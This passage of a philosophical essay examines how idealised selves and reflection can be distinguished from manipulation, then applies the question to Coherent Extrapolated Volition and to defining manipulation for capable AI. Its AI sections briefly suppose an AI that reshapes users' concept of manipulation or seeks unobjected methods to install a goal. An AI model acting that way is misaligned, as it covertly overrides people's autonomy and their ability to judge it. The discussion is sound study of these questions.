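People with firm convictions may be right to be careful about how they reflect. In an exchange with Carlsmith, Lukas Gloor considers an argument that everyone should defer to further reflection. If all good ways of reflecting lead to the same values, a person who sticks to her present convictions misses out on those values. If they lead to different values, all the outcomes have equal standing, so she loses nothing by deferring. On this argument, she should therefore act as if all good ways of reflecting lead to the same values.

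Gloor thinks this bet makes sense only for people whose values are still unformed. Someone with firm convictions also has something to lose, because an open-ended process may lead her to give up what she thought worth fighting for in exchange for a fairly arbitrary result. In his view, we can weigh this loss against the possible gain, since agreement between ways of reflecting and a firm conviction are attractive for the same reason. In both cases, people who reflect as well as they can feel drawn to certain goals. We could put his point roughly by letting p be the chance that good ways of reflecting agree, G what she would gain if they do, and L what she would lose if they don't. Deferring is then worthwhile when

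pG > (1 − p)L.

For someone with no settled values, L is close to zero and almost any chance of agreement is enough. For the altruist, L may be very large.

Gloor suggests that people like her use cautious procedures that fill in details without changing their convictions. For example, she might be unsure how much the interests of people not yet born should count. She could reflect on that for as long as she liked, with a guarantee that she would remain an altruist. Carlsmith finds this plausible, but adds that people who are very unsure of their values might choose such procedures too.

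Reflection in perfect conditions could also leave out experiences that shape what people care about. Many people come to care about poverty because they meet someone who urgently needs help. A self with unlimited time, in a world where nobody was waiting for help, would never feel that urgency, and might care more about designing a future society than about feeding anyone. Someone who already cares about hunger has reason to ask whether that change would be an improvement or a loss before she defers to such a self.

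Paul (2021) writes in *The Paradox of Empathy* that anyone committed to the truth should be open to evidence against her beliefs, but that a transformative change might corrupt her mind. Webb and Rosenbaum, in *Unbound Odysseus*, find two responses in Paul's work. One is that a person can rationally close her mind when keeping it open would harm her identity too much. The other is that we owe it to ourselves to remain open to discovery.

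Which response is better seems to depend on what the person is refusing. The altruist can refuse to read the novel and still consider the case for egoism by arguing with egoists, reading a plot summary, and asking readers what the book taught them. If she does, her caution is reasonable, because she is avoiding one powerful influence and not the whole question. If she also refused to look at evidence that her favourite charity did harm, her caution would protect a mistake. The father avoids his son-in-law altogether, and part of his contempt rests on beliefs about immigrants that an evening with one might correct. If his daughter had joined a sect and invited him to a month-long retreat, the same stubbornness would look sensible.

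The strength of a conviction is a poor guide to whether caution is reasonable, since people can become very sure of something by never listening to anyone who disagrees. Gloor's test doesn't account for this. He says that moral reflection is important to someone in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to change her mind. The father is equally certain that the dinner would change his mind and that he is right. L is huge for him only because he has spent years making sure that nothing reduced it.

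It also matters whether the person can reverse the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching big decisions gradually and delaying the point of no return, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The father, for example, could start with a cup of coffee. This is good advice when a person will still want to turn back if things go badly, but it would not have protected the altruist from the bookseller's milder novels.

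Real books and dinners can change the person who tries them, but an imaginary self that reads the egoist novel does the actual altruist no harm unless she defers to it. Gloor's argument therefore gives her a reason to keep the right to ignore her idealised selves, and much less reason to stop them from reading. An idealising subjectivist can't offer her that right. If he thinks her caution deserves respect, he has to limit which routes to an idealised self count, and the father must not be able to use that limit to avoid dinner.

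## Barring manipulation without asking for approval

Under an approval constraint, the father can keep the dinner off the route to his idealised self by refusing to go. A limit that didn't depend on his approval would remove this power and might still exclude the hypnotist. It could concern how much of the person survives the change, whether the influence would have worked with a different message, whether it had to stay hidden to work, or how the person acquired the new values. The egoist novel is a hard case for all of these limits.

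### Keeping her who she is

In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) allows idealising a person only as long as it does not turn her into someone else. Her idealised self may know as much as she could know while remaining the particular person she is.

Noggle reaches this limit through a slippery-slope argument. Dave is lonely and would be much happier with a cat, but it has never occurred to him to get one, so a theory has to count what he would want if he knew more. Similar cases require it to count what he would want with more experience, and then with a different character, until the idealised self has to look at every option from the standpoint of every kind of person Dave could become. Like Rosati, Noggle finds it hard to see why Dave should care what such a being wants.

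To stop the slide, Noggle pictures a person's mind as a web. Near the centre are her basic desires (such as those for food and love), her central projects (such as raising a family or fighting oppression), and the convictions through which she interprets everything else. Many of her other desires depend on these. Whims and passing perceptions lie at the edge, where they can change without disturbing the centre. A change preserves a person's integrity, in Noggle's sense, if and only if it preserves the attitudes that make up her self. Idealising may therefore correct the edge freely but must leave the centre largely intact.

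This also gives Noggle an answer to Enoch's question about why anyone should idealise. He would correct the desires at the edge to bring them into line with the ones at the centre, not to detect what is good. Dave already wants companionship, and wanting a cat would serve that desire better than his present indifference does.

An attitude is central because of how much else in the person's life depends on it, whatever she thinks of it. Noggle holds that when her core desires conflict with her wishes about what to desire, the core desires make her who she is. So a man who has built his whole life around winning, and wishes he hadn't, is still competitive.

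If the altruist has organised her work, friendships and spending around other people's needs, then a self without her altruism isn't her in the relevant sense, and Noggle's limit excludes the novel. The bookseller's four milder novels don't avoid this limit, because Noggle compares the final self with the actual person, not with the previous self. But the limit doesn't protect a woman who gives to charity mostly out of habit. Her generosity isn't central to who she is, so her idealised self may read the novel and stop being generous.

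The limit also protects bad central projects. Noggle imagines a future in which he has become a neo-Nazi, and he denies that what this man would want is relevant to his own good. By the same reasoning, what a reformed self would want is irrelevant to the good of someone who is a neo-Nazi now. Noggle seems willing to accept this. He thinks evil people might genuinely flourish by satisfying evil desires, and that this is part of what makes them evil.

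Noggle softens the result by separating two questions. The first is what makes a person's life go well for her, which concerns the self she has. The second is what kind of person she should be, which we answer by appealing to moral ideals or to ideas about which lives are admirable. He compares the first to asking what move to make in a game and the second to asking which game to play. So Noggle can say that the father would be a better man if he went to dinner, even if going would do nothing for his well-being.

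There is no sharp line between the two questions, because Noggle sees none between the centre of the web and its edge. In an example he takes from Rosati, a man he calls Randy has memorised Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and lives by it. Randy would like friends, and is puzzled that people find him rude. If friendship is also one of his core values, he may have to give up either friendship or Rand's teaching, and he can use the rest of his core to decide which. The father may be in the same position. If his love for his daughter supports more of his life than his contempt for immigrants does, Noggle's account could put the dinner on his route despite his refusal. Similarly, an altruist who also longs to be free of guilt might find her core divided over the egoist novel.

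Integrity is a poor test for manipulation because it depends on how much a person changes, not on what caused the change. A woman who loses her faith over ten years of honest study changes as much as one who loses it in a week of brainwashing. A hypnotist who planted a passion for expensive coffee would leave his victim's self intact. Noggle could reply, as Railton could about the nurse, that planting a passion isn't idealising, but that reply would exclude the hypnotist without appealing to integrity.

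A more basic objection is that an idealised self can have authority without being the same person. Perhaps galaxy Joe could speak for Joe without being Joe, provided he developed from Joe in the right way. Noggle has a partial answer, because he cares about whether the actual person can identify with the idealised self, not whether one individual continues to exist. He grants that the neo-Nazi might be the same individual as himself.

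But we can restate the objection in those terms. A woman of fifty may give excellent advice to the girl she was at twelve, though hardly any of the girl's central projects have survived. The woman's values grew out of the girl's, and that may be enough of a connection to give her advice authority. Noggle needs a reason why the connection must be closer, and the one he gives is that after a large enough change, the person "could no longer identify with the changed version of herself". This is very close to saying that she wouldn't accept that version as her own, and such acceptance is what an approval constraint requires.

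### Influence that would have worked with any message

Carlsmith considers a criterion, which he credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman, that it counts against the legitimacy of a method of persuasion if it would have worked whatever the message. The hypnotist could have made the nurse despise money as easily as love it, so his method is suspect. The property company's weekend course probably fails too, since people who have slept for three hours and chanted all morning might embrace poverty just as eagerly.

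This criterion is harder to apply to the egoist novel. If the method is the book itself, the novel passes, because a book that recommended generosity would be a different book and so a different method. If the method is a charming narrator who makes his opponents look foolish, the novel fails, because a writer could use such a narrator to recommend almost anything. But then *Oliver Twist* fails too, and nothing in the criterion shows which description of the method is right.

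Some innocent influences also work with almost any content. A man from Hull who loves the town would have loved Porto if he had grown up there, and children become attached to whichever family brings them up. Even tastes that nearly all humans share might have been quite different if evolution had gone another way. Few people would conclude that manipulation produced the man's love of Hull, or that his idealised self should lack it.

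There are also counterexamples on the other side, where an idea takes hold because of its content and we might still think it has captured people. A doctrine that promises endless happiness to believers and endless pain to doubters would lose most of its influence if the promises were milder. The egoist novel could be similar if its readers are worn out by guilt and permission to stop caring is the one message they can't resist. Its success would then depend entirely on its content, but an altruist would have no less reason to fear it.

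We usually distrust a method that can instil any belief or value because it is no guide to the truth. Enoch's argument about the watch prevents an idealising subjectivist from giving this reason when the question is what to value for its own sake. The subjectivist therefore needs another reason to be troubled that the same method could have made the nurse hate money.

A better version of the criterion would treat independence from content as a matter of degree, measured by how far an attitude responds to what its object is like. The man from Hull would probably not love the town if he had been hungry and lonely there, whereas the nurse's planted love of wealth might survive any amount of misery. This explains why love of one's home town seems healthier than love produced by hypnosis. But a thorough hypnotist could make the nurse's love of wealth respond very finely to interest rates and house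 prices, and not at all to whether she still had any friends. To say that it responds to the wrong things, we have to say which features of a life ought to affect how much someone values it, which is already a judgement about what is good.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Secrecy is another common mark of manipulation. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn uses it to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences. The standard example, which the philosopher Jon Elster made famous, is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thinks the fox's new preference isn't autonomous. Colburn agrees but thinks Elster doesn't adequately explain why.

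Colburn locates the fault in covert influence, where a person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox can't think, "I only believe that these grapes are sour because I can't reach them," and go on believing it in the same way. Colburn holds that such influence undermines autonomy because it means a person has decided on her preferences for herself to a lesser extent. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone deliberately adjusts what she wants. A footballer with ruined knees who sets out to enjoy swimming knows why he is doing it, and may be more autonomous as a result.

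Colburn's condition is met only if the influence depends on the person not knowing about it. Many people have never thought about why they like the music they like, but would go on liking it if someone told them, so the influences on their taste don't meet the condition.

This makes Colburn's condition easy to combine with full information, perhaps too easy. Full information already removes any preference that depends on not knowing where it came from, so the condition removes nothing further from the idealised self. A theorist could extend the condition to exclude any influence that would have failed if the person had known about it at the time. That would rule out a hypnotist who had to work in secret, even if the nurse is delighted when she later finds out.

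The egoist novel passes both versions. The altruist has learned in advance how the book would change her, and it would still change her. The bliss machine also passes, because nobody needs to hide what it does. Requiring transparency rules out influences that depend on concealment, but the ones that most trouble defenders of an approval constraint are powerful enough to work even when the person knows about them.

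The extended version also excludes some influences that seem harmless. Suppose a teacher secretly gives a nervous pupil easy sums for a month so that he will think he is good at mathematics. He gains confidence, works harder and comes to love the subject. The trick would have failed if he had known about it. Yet it would be strange to insist that his idealised self must lack his love of mathematics.

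Colburn's condition doesn't mention approval, but approval may still affect the result. Knowing about an influence can stop it in two ways. It can remove the grounds for a belief, as it does for the fox. It can also lead the person to reject the influence because she dislikes it, as when the student gave up a political cause on realising that he had joined it to impress a friend. A less proud student might have carried on. If the second way counts, the same influence is covert for the first student but not for the other, because only the first minds it.

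### Whether she would have resisted

The philosopher John Christman looks at how a desire developed. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, Christman adds a historical component to the theories of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. In those theories, the test is whether a person identifies with a desire on reflection, but a thorough manipulator can plant the identification too. Requiring the person's desires to fit together does not help either. Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that brainwashers can make a whole life coherent, as well as a single set of desires.

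Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out the three conditions that Christman proposes instead. A person is autonomous in relation to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not, or would not have been, due to factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

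The rationality in the third condition is minimal. Christman requires that the person's beliefs not obviously contradict one another and that their preferences be transitive, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk.

Christman's test gives different results depending on when the altruist attends to what the egoist novel does to her. If she attended to it before reading, she would certainly resist, so her future egoism seems to fail the first condition. But the novel changes her gradually. By the tenth chapter she may already find the narrator's contempt for charity appealing, and if she attends to the process then, she may not want to resist.

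Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, acknowledges two other difficulties. What someone would have done if she had reflected may depend on accidents that have nothing to do with her autonomy. A person may also feel differently about a trait than about how she came to have it. His example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates his crotchety old teacher's methods.

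In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman sets out a later version of the test that handles the case of the piano teacher. The test is now whether the person would feel deeply alienated from the trait itself if she reflected on it in light of its history. Someone alienated in this sense feels constricted by the trait, as if by an outside force, and wants to repudiate it and resist its effects. Christman imagines a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, and that she had suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she isn't autonomous with respect to it. The pianist, by contrast, can deplore his lessons without feeling alienated from his love of playing.

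This change reverses the verdict on the egoist novel. The reader knows that the book made her an egoist, and she does not feel alienated from her egoism. Her new values pass the later test, although they failed the earlier one if she attended to the process before she started reading, when she was still an altruist.

Christman does require that the reflection not result from distorting factors that guarantee a particular verdict. His examples are torture, intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to ask questions. The novel could be said to guarantee a verdict, since everyone who reads it approves of what it did. But people who had kind parents generally approve of their upbringing, partly because of that upbringing. If every influence that shapes a person's later opinion of it counts as distorting, hardly any of her values will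 pass. If only influences like the ones he lists count, the novel seems to pass, unless he can identify something it shares with torture but not with kind parenting.

Christman's test also applies to the values a person starts with. Suppose the altruist finds out that her mother taught her generosity by making her feel ashamed of every toy she owned. If learning this made her want to be rid of her generosity, the generosity would fail the test even before she read the novel. Noggle's account does not have this consequence, because it doesn't consider how a project became central. Christman's approach seems better here, since it would be odd to bar manipulation on the route to an idealised self but ignore manipulation that had already happened.

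However, Christman recognises that reflection can mislead. He discusses Thomas Hardy's Jude, who is deeply in love with his cousin Sue but tells himself that he feels only a relative's concern, because he is married to someone else. Jude would disown his love if he reflected, although it is the most authentic thing about him. When the altruist recoils from her future egoism, she may be reporting what matters most to her, or she may be disowning something authentic about herself, as Jude does.

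### Whether this is approval again

Christman's test brings back much of the approval constraint, because whether a person would have resisted a process, or would feel alienated from its result, depends on her own attitudes in specified conditions. He requires less than most defenders of approval would, since he thinks it is enough for someone to accept the tensions in her character ironically, without endorsing them. But an influence can still fail the test for one person and pass it for another only because they feel differently about it.

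Christman embraces the view that no process is excluded in itself, because the person's attitude can make any process compatible with autonomy. He says that whatever process a critic names as destroying autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. For her, the process would express self-government. A realistic example is a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his craving.

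The earlier version of the test therefore gives the father back the power that this kind of limit was supposed to take from him. He can keep the dinner off his route because he would resist its influence if he attended to it. The later version allows the dinner, because afterwards he would be glad to have lost his contempt. That seems right, but the later version allows the egoist novel for the same reason. It relies on the person's attitude after the change, and a thorough manipulator will have made sure that she approves by then.

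### Ann and her brainwashed double

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes two philosophers who end up with the same values. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented, but has decided after years of careful thought that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Neither woman knows he has done this. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as content.

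Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in relation to these values and Beth isn't. If he is right, no condition on what a person is like now can be enough for autonomy, because the two women are now alike in every relevant respect. The case also applies to idealised selves, because we could give the new Beth every fact and she would still want the old Beth to spend her Sundays in the office.

Some philosophers who follow Frankfurt deny that history matters in this way. They say that if Beth now stands wholeheartedly behind her values, those values are hers, and that nobody chose their first values anyway. Mele can accept the point about first values, because he doesn't require a person to have built herself from nothing. He requires only that she was not compelled to have her values. Roughly, someone is compelled to have an attitude if it came to her in a way that bypassed her capacities to control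 her mental life, she is practically unable to get rid of it, she did not arrange the bypassing herself, and she has no other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, apart from any that someone implanted in the same way.

Mele's conditions are much closer to a ban on manipulation than Christman's test is. Learning from a book, arguing with friends and going to dinner don't bypass the person's capacities, so they need nobody's approval, and the father can't object to them. The person's own attitudes matter only when something has bypassed her capacities, and then they can only make an otherwise forbidden route acceptable. If Beth had hired the brainwashers herself, for example, Mele's conditions wouldn't count her new values as compelled.

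It is hard to decide what counts as bypassing the capacities people normally use to control what they think. The altruist who reads the egoist novel surely uses these capacities when she follows the plot, compares its characters with people she knows, and asks herself whether the narrator has a point. But the author also chose which characters would be boring, and the altruist may not notice how much this affects her. If being moved without noticing why counts as bypassing, then most novels and most friendships bypass these capacities. If it doesn't, a ban on manipulation probably allows the egoist novel and so doesn't protect the altruist from it.

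### Forming an ordering of aims

Rosati returned to the subject in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), ten years after she proposed the two-tier test. She starts from the fact that people have far more preferences than they have the time or money to satisfy. They have only one life, and some things possible at twenty are no longer possible at sixty. Unless they select among their preferences and order them, they will satisfy few of them and won't function well as autonomous beings. So each person has the practical task of forming a coherent, stable and attractive ordering of aims, which amounts to a conception of her own good.

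This suggests judging routes by how they affect someone's ability to carry out the task. The dean's brainwashers gave Beth a coherent and stable ordering, but they did the ordering for her. The bliss machine may leave its user with a single aim and nothing to put in order. The egoist novel is harder to fault in this way. After reading it, the altruist has coherent and stable aims, and she may have thought hard about how to arrange them. They also attract her, though they would have repelled her a month earlier. If Rosati's condition requires the ordering to attract the person who will live by it, the novel passes. If the ordering has to attract the person as she was before she took the route, the condition is an approval constraint. If it has to be attractive in some sense that doesn't depend on either of them, the condition contains a standard of value.

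### The same novel in reverse

We can check whether a limit contains a hidden preference for altruism by applying it to the other novel, which turns egoists into altruists.

| Limit | Altruist reads the egoist novel | Egoist reads the altruist novel |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle's integrity | Excluded if altruism is central to her | Excluded if egoism is central to him |
| Independence from content | Depends how we describe the method | Depends how we describe the method |
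| Colburn's hidden influence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Christman's first test, applied before reading | Excluded | Excluded |
| Christman's later test, applied after reading | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mele's bypassing | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The two columns match in every row. In this sense, all four kinds of limit are neutral about which values a person should end up with, so a subjectivist can use them without assuming that altruism is better than egoism. For the same reason, none of them supports the conclusion most people want, that the first book corrupts its reader and the second improves him.

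A limit can be neutral about results and still depend on a judgement about which ways of changing are good. Someone has to decide which features of a life an attitude should respond to, which kinds of upbringing distort reflection, and which capacities a friend may bypass without doing wrong. These judgements don't favour altruists over egoists, but they are still about value, and the subjectivist must explain where they come from. If they come from the person's own values, her approval settles the matter after all. Otherwise, the subjectivist has accepted a standard of good change that holds whether or not she cares about it.

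Noggle's account depends less on such judgements than it might seem to. A psychologist could in principle find out how many of a woman's other desires rest on her altruism without judging whether altruism is good. But the psychologist couldn't find out how much of the centre may change before the new self loses its authority, or why the centre deserves protection when it consists of contempt for one's neighbours.

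Colburn's condition comes closest to avoiding a value judgement, at least where knowing about an influence stops it by removing the grounds for a belief. Whether the fox could still despise the grapes if he knew why he despised them is a psychological question. The author of the egoist novel could also meet this condition more easily than the others, by printing a warning on the cover.

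## Extrapolated volition: when someone else runs the process

A philosopher can ask what the altruist would want if she read the egoist novel, without actually giving it to her. But some AI researchers have wanted a powerful machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and then to act on the answer. The machine or its programmers would choose the route to these idealised selves, and everyone would be subject to the result.

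The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposes that if programmers could make a superintelligent machine do what they intend, they should have it predict what humanity would want under improved conditions, and act where those wishes agree. He means this only as a starting point, because the predicted wishes might include replacing the whole arrangement.

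### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, let him look inside, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed and later wish he had chosen box B. He also wanted the box with the diamond all along, and would have asked for box B if he had known the facts. These reasons all support giving him box B, but they may no longer all agree if the helper can change Fred's values. A hypnotist could make Fred delighted with an empty box, so that he never regretted choosing it, but he still wouldn't have the diamond he originally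 wanted.

In the example of the boxes, Fred lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code Fred would want a safe AI to have. To answer, Fred would need years of teaching and answers to moral questions he can't yet ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise himself in any of them.

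### Which clauses ask for approval

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition in one long sentence, which he calls poetic and explains clause by clause. Some clauses describe the end state, while others depend on what people approve of.

| Clause | Yudkowsky's explanation | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred learns where the diamond is | End state |
| "thought faster" | Fred has more time to think, or greater intelligence | End state |
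| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred loses traits he wishes he didn't have | Approval |
| "had grown up farther together" | People develop by dealing with one another, not alone in a padded cell | Route, without approval |
| "converges rather than diverges" | The machine leaves options open where it can't predict what people will decide | Limits what the machine acts on |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Strong, settled wishes can outweigh a weak and confused majority | Limits what the machine acts on |
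| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | The machine ignores desires and traits that Fred wouldn't want it to count | Approval |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | Approval |

Yudkowsky explains the third clause with the example of a planned murder. Fred has decided to kill Steve and claims to be protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of hatred one day. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Fred's own wish to hate less permits the change. By the same rule, a gentle man who wished he were ruthless would get a ruthless idealised self. Yudkowsky expects most people to wish they were kinder, but admits he may be wrong.

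The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" is the clearest requirement that the person approve of the process. The machine must determine whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out his volition. But Yudkowsky writes of what a person *would* want included, which again raises the question of whether to consult Fred as he is or an improved Fred.

Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolation must climb in steps "from the foothills of your current self". We can first ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the self he would become by that standard, and so on. This avoids the circularity of asking what Fred would count as wisdom if he were wiser.

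This avoids the circle, because adding facts doesn't require a definition of wisdom. But Fred might not approve of the first step, and the same starting point may lead to different results. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions may also lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. But if programmers used that condition to choose among the final definitions, they would be relying on their own idea of what is good, and he thinks they deserve no more say than anyone else.

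A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three improvements, all concerning the end state: people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did while considering all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also suggests three rough measures for judging a predicted volition:

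- **Spread** is how unpredictable it is. If there is a 30% chance that a woman will want a banana tomorrow, her volition has spread.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself. She might not want the banana if she got it, but complain if she didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to her as she is now, and how firm the steps were that led to it.

Path dependence would show up as spread. If the altruist's fully informed selves disagreed because they had read different books, Yudkowsky would not want the machine to pick one of those selves. He wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, when spread and muddle are too great.

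Distance looks more like a limit on the route. A volition is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. It is at medium distance if she would need long education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect. It is at long distance if she would find it incomprehensible, as Joe finds galaxy Joe's wish for tiny mirrors.

Only short distance requires anything like the actual person's approval. The egoist novel could pass the test for medium distance, because the altruist finds egoism obvious after reading it. The measure also depends on who does the explaining, since a skilled manipulator might get her to agree in ten minutes to something an honest teacher couldn't persuade her of in a year.

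Distance doesn't rule out a route to an idealised self. Yudkowsky first proposes that as a future self becomes more distant, its power to demand something should weaken much faster than its power to forbid something. If there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying it. Later in the essay, he decides that such rules might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct. He then treats them as rules that a good future society might have but the starting procedure may not need.

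Yudkowsky is stricter about human helpers. He thinks that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept Fred's answer and not claim to be carrying out his real wishes, because people predict each other's volitions badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. This justifies requiring Fred's approval as a protection against bad helpers, but it doesn't show that his volition depends on his approval. The protection would also matter less if the helper were a machine that predicted Fred well.

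Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it, on behalf of everyone. He worries that this would let people from the past veto the future. He thinks that if American abolitionists in 1800 had seen the year 2000, most would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition itself. He leaves open whether the machine would need such a judge.

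### The philosophers' objections

Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 (2013) ask whether the standard objections to idealised advisers also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. They consider a version for one person, which they call Personal CEV, because working out what humanity wants may require first working out what individuals want.

In one usage, an agent is "idealised" if only its end state matters, and "extrapolated" if it is what the original person would become through certain changes or experiences. Yudkowsky's proposal uses extrapolation, so its definition includes a route from the actual person to the extrapolated one. But requiring a route doesn't by itself rule out hypnosis, which is also a change someone could undergo.

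Two of Sobel's objections become more alarming when a machine might carry out an idealised self's advice, which a philosopher could dismiss as a strange result. An idealised self that lived many lives under temporary amnesia might go insane when its memories returned. Or, having known such a high level of existence, it might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, as someone might think she would be better off dead than living with a severe brain injury.

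Muehlhauser and his co-author suggest a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine simulates versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another. This lets the machine handle disagreement, and no member needs amnesia because none has to live every life. But it may not answer the worry about being better off dead, and no member can compare their own life with all the others. If most of the possible lives lead to madness, a parliament chosen at random could also have a mad majority.

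Choosing the members also brings back the problem of manipulation, since anyone who could add enough hypnotised versions of the nurse to her parliament would control the vote.

Their main defence is that Personal CEV is a way of finding out roughly what is valuable for someone, not a definition of it, so some mistakes are acceptable. An idealising subjectivist can't use this defence, because the defence treats the procedure like Enoch's watch, which measures a time that doesn't depend on the watch.

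A commenter on their article describes a way to avoid teaching the person anything. Suppose a man is about to drink bleach because he thinks it is water. The machine models how he decides, separates his values from his beliefs, replaces his beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. Since he is taught nothing, there is no order of learning to affect the result, and nobody can use the teaching to manipulate him. But this works only if his values and beliefs separate cleanly, and the commenter expects a model of a real person to be far messier. If learning something would change his values, the machine would have to simulate the learning, and the order could matter again.

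### When every want has an outside cause

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) looks for an exact difference between advising someone and manipulating her. He wants a definition that a very capable AI could follow without finding loopholes, but doubts that one exists.

In Byrnes's example, Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace this action back to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks they can do so only because they picture a person's will as having no earlier causes. But Ahmed's wants always have earlier causes, including his upbringing and the hormones his empty stomach releases. An AI that understood Ahmed well enough could trace all his desires back to such causes, so it couldn't identify manipulation by asking whether a desire came from outside him.

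Byrnes is right that outside influence can't be what makes something manipulation. But outside influences can differ in ways that matter. Mele's conditions, for example, distinguish influences that bypass a person's capacities from those that work through them. Byrnes therefore also has to show that more specific definitions of manipulation fail, and he considers several.

One definition compares what someone wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. The AI researcher Max Harms proposed penalising any difference, as a stopgap. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replies that he means only what a person values for its own sake. So the AI may tell her that a shop is closed, but it shouldn't tell her harrowing stories that make her care more about pigs. The penalty would protect the altruist from the egoist novel, but it would also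 stop the AI from helping Giang to value frivolity, even though he wants to value it.

On another definition, influence is counsel if it moves a person towards what she would conclude by herself with unlimited time and good conditions, and manipulation if it moves her away from that conclusion. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but asks whether such reflection has a definite result and whether unlimited time would drive her mad. The definition is also no use to a theorist who needs to exclude manipulation before saying which idealised self counts.

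Perhaps the AI should not care what she ends up wanting, though Byrnes replies that nobody can explain a difficult new idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. A commenter suggests that the AI should aim for full understanding of the evidence but not for any particular conclusion. This describes an honest teacher quite well, and it would exclude the hypnotist. But a librarian who didn't want to convert anyone could still lend the altruist the egoist novel, and the novel would change her just as much.

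### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter on Byrnes's post says that people can consent to manipulation, which then becomes something like therapy or coaching. Another answers that some people who consent to coaching later feel manipulated. They had agreed because they expected good results from this coach, but they had not agreed to whatever the coach might do.

One could also instruct the AI never to influence someone in ways she would consider manipulation, and to report doubtful cases to her. A critic imagines an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies and looks for methods he wouldn't object to at the time. Beforehand, he expects that he would be severely manipulated, although his later self would deny it. The defender replies that if an honest and obedient AI can talk him into wanting ponies, he must like ponies a lot. They disagree about whether the critic's earlier or later self should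 judge what counts as manipulation, so the instruction doesn't settle the matter.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes an AI that changes its users' idea of manipulation until they regard covert influence that bypasses their reason as legitimate persuasion. The paper offers this case as a reason to think that the criteria for manipulation don't depend entirely on what people believe about it.

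One commenter prefers to ask whether a change is legitimate, and borrows a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Roughly, a person should trust the opinion she expects to hold later. If P₁ is her probability now and P₂ her probability later, then

P₁(X | P₂(X) = r) = r.

If she learned that tomorrow she would be 70% confident of something, she should be 70% confident of it today. There are exceptions, such as when she expects to be drunk or to have forgotten what she ate for lunch. The commenter calls a change legitimate if it respects this principle, and extends the idea to preferences. For example, many people know they would want more heroin if they tried it, but don't trust that change. This is close to Rosati's second condition, and the father could use it to refuse dinner. The commenter admits that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

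Another reply combines the judgements of many possible future selves. A commenter describes, with low confidence, a proposal from the research group ARC Theory. The AI takes an action only if the selves that would result from all its possible actions approve of that action on the whole. These selves can ask an honest AI what would have happened otherwise. In a simple version, with p(a) as the weight given to action a, and v(a, A) as 1 if the self resulting from a approves of A and −1 if it objects, the AI takes A only if

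Σ p(a) v(a, A) > 0.

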